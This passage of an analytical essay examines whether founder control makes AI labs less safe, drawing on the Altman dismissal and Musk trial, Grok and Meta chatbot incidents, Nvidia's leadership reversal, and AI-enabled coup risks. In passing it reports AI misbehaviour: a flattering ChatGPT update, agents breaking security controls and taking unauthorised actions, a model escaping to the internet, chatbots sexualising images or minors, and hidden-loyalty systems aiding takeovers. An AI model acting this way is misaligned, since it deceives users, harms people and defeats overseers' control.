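The most concrete complaint was about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reported Toner's testimony that the directors had found out online. Shivon Zilis, then also a director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and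 did not foresee how popular it would become, so its managers may have thought the launch did not need the board's attention.

Murati's evidence was probably the hardest to dismiss. In September 2022, more than a year before the crisis, she complained in a private memo to Altman that "constant panic" over projects, people and goals was causing chaos and churn. Her later testimony concerned his honesty as well as his management. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" after a long pause.

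She also accused him of undermining her and of telling different people opposite things. Yet The Standard's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She had feared the company would fall apart.

One allegation was directly about safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had agreed to let the company skip a safety procedure (Futurism, 2026). Sutskever's memo covered what appears to be the same dispute, over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before an internal safety board. But his evidence was Murati's account and her screenshots, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

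If the allegation is true, it matters even if the model was harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct from a chief executive, however the model turned out. He assumed that Musk's lawyers had their facts right, since it was not his role to decide that. The allegation is also compatible with WilmerHale's conclusion about safety, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive's assurances even if they think the company's products are safe.

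#### Altman's answers

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said, "I believe so." When Musk's lawyer said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to The Standard. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attacks on Altman "character assassination", and the company's lawyers pointed out that most employees had signed the letter supporting his return.

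Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's side also questioned Altman about his investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Documents showed that the investments were worth billions of dollars. Altman said he generally stepped aside when there might be a conflict of interest. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about the investments and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy.

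Testimony at the trial also reflected poorly on Musk. Altman testified that in 2017 Musk had wanted complete control of a proposed for-profit arm, at least in its early days, and would not sign a contract to give it up later. Altman said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Altman also said OpenAI was started partly because of a belief that nobody should control such powerful AI alone, "no matter how good their intents are". Sutskever said Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive to him.

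#### How much weight does the testimony deserve?

Almost every witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the dismissal and had reason to defend it. Murati runs her own AI company. Taylor and Achiam held positions at OpenAI. Sutskever also founded a rival company, but he had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so he had a financial reason to go easy on Altman. He still confirmed that he had written the accusation of lying and had believed it.

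The accounts are also not fully independent. Sutskever, Murati and the two former directors all described similar behaviour, but Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied partly on Sutskever's memo. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if each had seen a different lie instead of reading the same screenshots. Accounts of the ChatGPT launch don't have this problem, because Toner and Zilis were both on the board when it happened.

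It is well established that several senior people had stopped trusting Altman, and that two former directors said the board had no advance notice of a major launch. Deliberate deception by Altman remains an allegation, which he denies.

### What the court decided

On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had brought his claims too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits.

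The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the verdict neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about Altman. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what happened in 2023, because the claims were about a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the dismissal came up only as evidence. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

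### The New Yorker investigation and the OpenAI Files

Journalists and campaigners have tried to judge Altman's conduct outside the courts. In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a long collection of concerns about the company's leadership, governance and culture. Nolan (2025) noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press and that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

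The collection is more useful as an index than as new evidence, since a claim repeated in a memo, a newspaper and a report still depends on the person who first made it. Some entries are first-hand, such as the statement by Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". His complaint was about the company's priorities, and it is just as serious whether or not Altman misled anyone.

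*Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the New Yorker's 16,000-word investigation of April 2026, for which Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman over a dozen times. They obtained Sutskever's memos and others by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

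Farrow and his fellow reporters found no single act that explained the dismissal. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that most of their sources could not rely on what Altman told them, even about trivial things. Colleagues recalled that Altman had apparently claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said the claim was probably a joke. Other allegations were serious, including that he hid financial interests and misled directors and executives about safety testing.

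The journalists also reported that OpenAI's leaders once considered making rival governments, including China and Russia, bid for its technology, and that some employees threatened to quit over the plan. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas under discussion and that nothing came of it. If the account is right, employees did challenge OpenAI's leaders, but it is unclear whether their objections ended the plan.

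Altman told the journalists that he had been something of a people pleaser, that this had caused problems, and that he had changed over time. He also defended some of his changes of position as responses to new circumstances. Farrow found this explanation more plausible than the darker ones that Altman's harshest critics prefer.

Farrow and Marantz also spent months checking lurid rumours about Altman's private life and found no evidence for them. Many people had repeated the rumours to them as common knowledge, and rivals, including intermediaries of Musk, were spreading them. The number of people who repeat a claim about a founder is a poor guide to whether it is true. This applies to claims about honesty too, unless the people repeating them saw the conduct themselves.

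### Why did the dismissal fail?

The directors let Altman return even though they still had the legal power to keep him out. Four directors remained after they removed Altman and Brockman from the board, so when Sutskever changed sides, the other three could still have outvoted him.

The directors' lack of information partly explains what happened. Directors who depend on the chief executive for what they know are likely to learn of important events late and misread their own company, and OpenAI's directors did both. They did not hear about ChatGPT from management. Sutskever, who worked alongside OpenAI's staff every day, had not expected them "to feel strongly either way" about losing Altman, and directors who mostly saw the company at board meetings were in a worse position to guess. But a lack of information doesn't explain why the board said so little once the revolt began, even though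 it had 52 pages of accusations and its own interim chief executive was still demanding evidence.

Poor preparation explains that better. If poor preparation was the main problem, even people who shared the board's doubts should have turned against the board because of how it acted, and Murati did. She had supplied the screenshots and did not think Altman was always honest, yet she wanted him kept and asked the directors for better reasons. Shear's demand for evidence also fits this explanation, as does Sutskever's own verdict that the process was "rushed" because the board lacked experience.

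The directors had reasons for secrecy. Altman had already discussed with Sutskever whether Toner should leave the board, and a slow inquiry might have given him time to win over a director or get one replaced. Publishing the evidence could have exposed Murati as its source and invited a lawsuit. But the board could have kept its plans secret until the vote and still given senior staff a prepared account of its reasons that afternoon. It could also have made sure beforehand that its interim chief executive would support the decision.

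Cynics attribute the employees' revolt to their shares, which would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed. If money drove the revolt, employees with large holdings should have signed sooner than those with small ones. No such comparison is available, and almost everyone signed, so there would be little variation to study. Sutskever, who owned equity, testified that he was not worried about losing it. The three independent directors, who owned none, were the last to hold out, but they had also made the decision and had the most reason to defend it.

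The letter is weaker evidence of employees' support for Altman than the number of signatures suggests. A researcher might own $1 million of OpenAI shares and slightly prefer a different chief executive. The company would survive if 50 colleagues left, and the researcher could stay, but if 600 left, the shares would be worthless and the research would stop, whoever was in charge. Once the researcher expects a mass departure, signing is the best way to prevent one. The same reasoning applies to someone who owns no shares and cares only about the work or their colleagues.

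Microsoft's leverage made that mass departure believable. Investors had no vote, so any influence they had on the outcome must have come another way, and the job offers are an obvious candidate. The offers meant that hundreds of employees could threaten to quit without facing unemployment, and that the board risked seeing them do the same work for a company the nonprofit did not control. Farrow also said that Altman won back his job partly by persuading investors that the board had dismissed him over something vague. Microsoft received only an observer's seat, which suggests that it cared more about restoring stability than about gaining formal power.

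The leverage and the poor preparation probably combined to defeat the board. A better explanation might have kept Murati and some senior staff on the board's side, and then fewer people would have expected everyone to leave. But Microsoft would still have been able to hire the staff. A board with excellent evidence might still have lost, although it would have had a much better chance.

Another possibility is that the dismissal failed because it was a mistake. The accusations may have been false, or true but not serious enough to justify the damage. If they were false, a proper inquiry should have cleared Altman, and his accusers should have backed down as they learned more. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct did not mandate removal partly fits this explanation, as does the new board's confidence in him. But Toner, McCauley and Murati repeated their criticisms under oath more than two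 years later. Sutskever regretted his part in the dismissal and the weakness of his research, but testified that he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety-review dispute.

It is easier to argue that the accusations were true but did not justify the damage caused by dismissing Altman. Murati seems to have thought something like this at the time, and a director could reasonably have preferred a warning, closer supervision or a planned succession. Altman's return does not settle the matter, because the pressure that brought him back had little to do with whether he had misled the board. The employees signed their letter before anyone had investigated, and Microsoft would have had the same reasons to hire them even if everything in the memo had been true.

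## What do xAI, Meta and Nvidia add to the evidence?

OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss their chief executive but could not make the decision last. Directors at xAI and Meta would have even less chance of removing theirs, because Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control the votes. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has less than 4% of his company's votes. If voting control makes companies less safe, there should be cases at xAI and Meta in which somebody objected to a danger and lost because nobody could overrule the founder. Both companies have had serious failures, and staff at both reportedly objected, but it is much harder to show that the founder's voting control decided the outcome.

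### xAI and the Grok incidents

Grok is a chatbot that also answers people publicly on X, the social network Musk controls. Its behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, standing instructions xAI adds to every conversation. One edit to that prompt can change the answers millions of people see.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its prompts, have someone review every change, and monitor Grok's answers around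 the clock. Many people suspected Musk's involvement because he had often claimed that white South Africans face persecution, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

If xAI's explanations are true, the problem in both cases was too little control, because a single employee could rewrite the instructions of a widely used product without a second person checking. Staff might also make changes unprompted because they think a powerful founder would like them, but that is only a guess about what happened here.

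Musk's part in the next incident is somewhat clearer. In June 2025 he publicly called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail", complained that it was repeating the established media, and said he was working on it. On July 4 he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologised, and traced the behaviour to instructions that had been live for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

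Musk said publicly that he wanted Grok's political answers to change. It is unknown whether he approved those instructions or whether anybody warned him about them.

#### Sexualised images of real people

The most serious incident began in late December 2025, when users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in underwear or sexual poses, and that it would post the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

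The group examined a sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million, so its estimate for children implies about 100 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone could move the total by about a fifth in either direction, but even the lower figure would be more than 18,000.

Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, "literally zero", and that Grok makes images only when users ask for them. Both his denial and the accusation could be accurate, because a picture of a child in a bikini could be sexualised without being naked. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and said a few days later that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

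CNN reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that staff had repeatedly raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk himself. It said Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok, and had complained about restrictions on its image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Three people who had worked on safety at xAI announced their departures around the same time, but they did not publicly blame the image feature. The Washington Post reported in February that X's safety staff had warned managers that its AI tools might produce illegal sexual images, and that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

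If these accounts are right, they describe all three steps by which a dominant leader can lead to a safety failure: Musk underrated a risk, warnings had no effect, and no one else could insist on stricter limits. The evidence would be stronger if a named witness or a document showed Musk rejecting an objection to this feature. A general dislike of restrictions makes such a rejection more plausible but doesn't prove it, and staff may leave for many reasons.

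Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations in January 2026. An investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. These investigations also concern the companies' duties, such as whether X assessed the risks before it introduced the feature. A regulator could find that X failed in those duties without establishing who inside the company made the decision.

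These incidents all began before SpaceX acquired xAI, so SpaceX's unusual rules on removing Musk cannot explain any of them. They may still be evidence about Musk's control, because he already controlled xAI.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

The evidence about Meta is better because some of it comes from the company's own documents. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set standards for what its chatbots could say. One passage allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said such passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

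Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, public policy and engineering departments had approved the standards, so it is hard to attribute the passage to one dominant leader. Several people whose jobs included preventing this kind of mistake had a chance to stop it. They may have known that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions, or they may have missed a few bad lines in a very long document.

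The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits on Meta's chatbots and that employees had raised concerns about sexual conversations with minors. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards and called the newspaper's tests of its chatbots contrived. In August, Reuters cited two people who said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

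#### The New Mexico filings

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. In court filings that became public in January 2026, the state's lawyers quoted internal Meta messages from early 2024 about romantic chatbots. Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as people under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, agreed.

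Their objection seems to have at least partly worked. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg thought that adults should not be able to use such chatbots for romance, and that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers. But notes of a meeting that month show he wanted the rules overall to be less restrictive than his staff had proposed. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the executives in charge of the product had refused, calling it Zuckerberg's decision.

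New Mexico argued that Zuckerberg had overridden his safety staff. Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked documents, and that even these showed him ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. The record partly supports both accounts. Zuckerberg appears to have accepted the objection to chatbots that posed as minors but rejected the one about parental controls, so internal challenge at Meta existed but did not always prevail.

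The messages date from the time of the decisions, but the one about parental controls is a second-hand account of Zuckerberg's decision. Its writer was repeating other executives, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive's name to end an argument.

The harm is less well documented than the decision. The rules permitted sensual conversations with children, but they do not show how many children had one or how it affected them. Reuters also reported the death of a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man, who fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real. Parental controls would not have helped him, but the case suggests that the chatbots' romantic behaviour could endanger people.

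Meta announced parental controls in October 2025 and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. By then it had faced news reports, letters from state attorneys general, and a Senate inquiry. Outside pressure seems to have brought about restrictions that staff had been unable to get nearly two years earlier.

Zuckerberg could have refused parental controls without his 61% of the votes, because any chief executive can turn down a feature. The votes would have mattered if directors had wanted to reverse the decision but gave up because he could replace them. The published messages are between staff and executives, so they don't show whether that happened. The reports about xAI don't show whether it happened there either.

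### Nvidia's chief executive resigns and returns

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, but it does not decide whether labs release their models. It is a useful contrast because its founder, Jensen Huang, had none of the usual protection. *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he owned about 3.58% of the shares in March 2026 and that each share carries one vote. The investment firms Vanguard and BlackRock each owned more than 7%, so either could outvote him roughly two to one. Nvidia's bylaws let the board remove the chief executive at any time and for any reason.

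On November 8, 2026, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate press reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The reports concerned his relationship with a former executive of an Nvidia customer, a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denied that she was a spy. The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former federal prosecutor, to run the inquiry.

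*Jensen Huang Is Out at Nvidia*, by Sunny K S, cites a Reuters report that directors met on November 11 to consider removing Huang. He resigned the next day. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason. It named the finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and a director, Harvey Jones, as the board's first chair.

Jensen Huang got his job at Nvidia back a week after Whitehead and Nash (2026) published *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*. His resignation had looked like proof that a founder without special votes is answerable to the board. Whitehead and Nash contrasted him with Musk, whom SpaceX's board cannot dismiss, and warned that Nvidia might be one of the last powerful AI companies whose board could dismiss its founder.

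#### Why did the board change its mind?

Jones told investors on November 17 that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later, all ten directors voted to reinstate him. In between, the board came under pressure from a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price and a campaign by technology founders, including Musk (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The shares were up about 34% by midday on the day of his return.

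President Trump also intervened. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang, and the White House confirmed that he was "totally involved". The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do."

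Nvidia gave a different account. It said in a statement that its directors had met Huang several times and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that senior officials had given them confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. The directors' own investigator had not yet finished the inquiry. The directors may have learned something reassuring, but they did not explain what it was or why they could not wait for the inquiry to end.

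One explanation is that the directors were too close to Huang. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) found that four of the ten had joined in the 1990s, three of them in 1993, when Nvidia was founded. The lead independent director used to chair the law firm that has long represented the company. Nada Kakabadse, a governance specialist interviewed for the article, said that directors stop being independent after about eight years.

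Long friendships with Huang are a weak explanation for the board's reversal, because the same people had unanimously accepted his resignation 11 days earlier. In between, the directors could see every day from the share price how much keeping him out was costing investors. Dan Ives, an investment analyst quoted by Nolan, thought the board "had no choice". It could legally have refused to take him back, but directors who owe a duty to shareholders would have found it hard to defend such large losses while the man investors wanted was available.

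The pressure to reinstate the chief executive came mainly from staff and Microsoft at OpenAI in 2023, and from the stock market and the president at Nvidia. Neither chief executive had voting control, but both were back within two weeks. A founder without voting control can still be hard to replace if the company depends on their reputation, or if investors believe it does, because that belief is enough to move the share price. Huang told senators in December that Nvidia did not name an heir apparent and relied on its many experienced executives. A board with a successor ready might have found it easier to resist the pressure.

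Nvidia still differs from SpaceX, whose founder can't be removed without his own vote. Nvidia's shareholders vote on its directors every June, and the board can dismiss Huang if the inquiry goes badly. The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026) gives two predictions from early December. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, thought Huang's dismissal was the most likely outcome, while Bill Birmingham, an investment researcher, expected the directors to do nothing before the investigation ended.

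#### What does this have to do with safety?

xAI, Meta and Nvidia add little to the evidence so far. Huang resigned after questions about his personal conduct and national security, not after a dispute in which he overruled someone who had warned him about a dangerous product. His resignation shows that a founder with few votes can lose the job, at least for 11 days, but not that he dominated decisions before then or that Nvidia was safer because he could be replaced.

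The possible harm is that restricted AI chips reached China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang accepted at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into the country. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He said this applied to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer at the centre of the affair, and denied giving confidential information to its former executive.

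Whether anyone had warned Nvidia is still in dispute. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a Republican senator was demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company. The case would be relevant to executive dominance if officials gave specific warnings about Megaspeed and Huang dismissed them, but if no warning reached him, it would be a failure of monitoring.

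*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accusing Huang of risking national security for profit. Senator Katie Britt suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance, not naivety. These are politicians' accusations made at a hearing, so they are weak evidence about Huang's character.

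How Nvidia uses its new checks may be more informative. Its board created a standing committee to oversee export controls and national security. The company also announced a new post of chief compliance officer, who would report to a committee of directors. It later changed the plan to have the officer report partly to Huang, according to The Straits Times. Many compliance officers report to a chief executive, but this one's work will include sales that Huang has had to defend under oath. An officer who depends on Huang for a budget or promotion may be slower to tell the directors something Huang would dislike.

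### Have labs with dispersed control done better?

The failures at xAI and Meta count for less against founder control because similar things happen elsewhere. In April 2025, OpenAI, whose chief executive has no controlling vote, released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's own review said that some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Despite this warning, the company went ahead because other tests and early users' reactions looked good. It withdrew the update within days.

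Other labs have faced allegations of severe harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In December, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, much as users did with Grok. Whitehead and Nash add that AI agents from unnamed frontier labs have broken through security controls and taken unauthorised actions on other people's systems.

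Grok's image scandal was probably the largest of these incidents, measured by the number of people whose pictures were misused. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users was live for less time, and OpenAI withdrew it voluntarily. But a lawsuit over a death is at least as serious as an offensive post, and there is no agreed way to count both on one scale. On this evidence, it would be wrong to say that labs with dispersed control have had few serious incidents. They may have had fewer for their size, or corrected them faster, but nobody has the figures to show it.

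Counting incidents would not settle whether control by one person affects safety. Suppose someone ranked Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Alibaba by their safety records. The strongest possible result would be that SpaceX and Meta, each controlled by one person, came last. But there are 15 ways to choose two companies out of six, so this would happen one time in 15 even if control had no effect and every order were equally likely.

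- Possible pairs: (6 × 5) ÷ 2 = 15
- Chance that SpaceX and Meta come last by luck: 1 ÷ 15 = 6.7%

Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they take such a pattern seriously, and six companies are too few to produce one. The actual record is also much less clear than this invented ranking.

More companies would help, but the existing ones differ in too many other ways. Grok often answers in public, where anyone can see and share a bad reply, while most ChatGPT conversations are private. Meta's chatbots are built into social networks that many teenagers use. xAI entered the market late and promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, a strategy that a hired chief executive might also have chosen. Companies that look hard for their own failures and publish them will also seem more dangerous than companies that do neither.

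Following one company through a change of control would avoid some of these problems. Neither xAI nor Meta has had one, since Musk and Zuckerberg have been in charge from the start. Nvidia changed its leader, but Kress had only 11 days, which is too short a time to judge a company's safety.

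## Is founder control more dangerous or more useful in an AI lab?

Six companies are too few to show whether founder control makes a lab less safe, so for now the answer depends on reasoning about how bad the worst decisions could be and who would make them if the founder did not.

### Why a good average may not be enough

Powerful chief executives tend to have more extreme results, both good and bad. Investors can manage this risk by owning shares in many companies, since gains at one offset losses at another. Safety does not average out this way. Making one lab's model far safer than it needs to be does nothing for the people whom another lab's model harms. Some harms also cannot be reversed, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

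Suppose every major release had a measurable safety margin, and a margin below zero meant a disaster. Under each of two kinds of leader, the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 2, and only the spread differs.

- Standard deviation of 1: zero is 2 standard deviations below the average, so the chance of disaster is 2.3%
- Standard deviation of 1.5: zero is 1.33 standard deviations below the average, so the chance is 9.1%

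The average release is equally safe under both leaders, but disasters are four times as likely under the second. That leader would have to raise the average margin from 2 to 3 to lower the risk to 2.3%. With an average of 2.5, the second leader would be better at safety than most but still about twice as likely as the first to cause a disaster (4.8%). The gap also grows with the number of labs. If five labs each made one such release and their risks were unrelated, the chance of at least one disaster would be 11% with the narrow spread and 38% with the wide one.

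The increase from 1 to 1.5 is invented, and the real increase could be smaller. If founders widened the spread of safety margins by the 18.5% that Adams and colleagues found for share returns, the chance of disaster would be about 4.6%, double the original figure. But nobody has measured that spread at any lab, and share returns may be a poor guide to it. A founder who applied the same strict test to every release, whatever the commercial pressure, might even narrow the spread.

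### When a lab needs fewer people to agree

However many votes a founder has, other people still have to build the model, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would weaken this limit on power. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, but a leader who can replace them with AI no longer needs their cooperation.

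AI already does much of the work inside labs. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's plans to go public, the company reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's software, and that a typical engineer produced about eight times as much as in 2024. Engineers who direct that work can still object to it, but a project that once needed 100 of them may eventually need five.

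Suppose each person who learns of a dangerous order has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others.

- 100 people know: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4% chance that somebody objects
- Five people know: 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The AI systems that replace the other 95 might object too, but copies of the same model don't make independent judgements. A model trained to refuse such orders may do so more reliably than employees who are worried about their jobs, but without that training every copy will probably comply. Davidson and colleagues imagine a lab where managers successfully argue that extra ethical limits would reduce productivity, and the AI engineers then follow any legal instruction. The lab in their example makes the important decision, about how to train the model, long before anyone gives a dangerous order.

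Staff do not always restrain a chief executive. At OpenAI, they helped bring Altman back after the board dismissed him. A more automated lab would have depended less on its staff, so the board might have had a better chance of making the dismissal last. But when a founder controls the lab, the board has little chance of removing the founder anyway, so automation mostly removes a reason for the founder to listen to staff.

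### Could the head of a lab seize power?

Davidson and colleagues mainly warn that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They argue that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier labs are the most likely to do so. They say the danger grows if AI systems that obey one leader replace people in important institutions, if somebody builds systems with a hidden loyalty, or if a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves.

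A chief executive could do any of this without special shares. Founder control would still matter, because directors who became suspicious could not remove the founder. But the power to remove someone only helps if somebody finds out what they are doing, and according to the paper, hidden loyalties are likely to be hard to detect, especially for outside auditors with weaker AI than the lab's.

The argument depends on several things that may not happen. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, which they acknowledge was well beyond the systems of 2025. AI has advanced a good deal since then, which weakens this objection. The first two dangers also require governments and armies to give AI important work without adequate checks, and Davidson and colleagues expect a lot of scrutiny there. Rival labs with similar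 models would also make it harder for one leader to gain a decisive advantage. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single dominant project would be much riskier, but think the risk would still be serious with several competing ones.

They make no claim about how many people would try to take power, but they point out that someone might do it out of a belief that the alternative was a global catastrophe, rather than out of vanity. Choosing leaders who care about safety would not exclude that motive and might select for it.

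One reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* questioned whether a human takeover would at least prevent a takeover by AI. The plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily have people monitor them, so systems with aims of their own could more easily take power themselves. If that is right, the risks from ambitious people and from uncontrolled AI add to each other.

These risks are a reason to limit what any one executive can do unobserved. Nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely they are, and they are not evidence against any current founder.

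The heads of two labs have raised milder versions of the same concern. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned about companies like his own. He listed AI companies, after governments, among those who might misuse powerful AI to gain control over other people, because they run large data centres, understand their models best and can influence millions of users. He admitted that his position made this awkward to write. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

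In August, Altman told a podcaster that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI while everyone else lost their say (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). He thought fear of AI could cause this, because people who want to protect the world may decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a dig at Amodei. Whether or not Altman meant him, the point is a problem for the argument that founder control makes AI safer, since founders who think nobody else would be careful enough have the most reason never to give up their votes.

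### Does caution need protecting from investors?

People who favor founder control on safety grounds assume that investors would punish a lab for caution, because a delay immediately costs the lab revenue while much of the benefit goes to people who own no shares.

An early test came on November 30, 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they behave as people intend. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American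 labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so the founders faced no obvious investor revolt. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or thought six weeks too short to matter. They may also have seen no point in objecting when they could not win a vote, and a share price can move for many reasons on any one day. Still, the jump gives little support to the idea that markets punish caution.

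It is also unclear whether the founders' votes made the delay possible. Any chief executive can postpone a training run, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's directors already protected Amodei from impatient shareholders. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures to reach the internet without permission. Altman has no controlling vote, so a lab can pause without founder control, at least after a scare. But OpenAI's nonprofit parent protects it from investors too. Ordinary investors cannot choose most of the board at any of the six companies compared earlier, so none shows how a lab accountable to them would have behaved.

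#### How much did the delay achieve?

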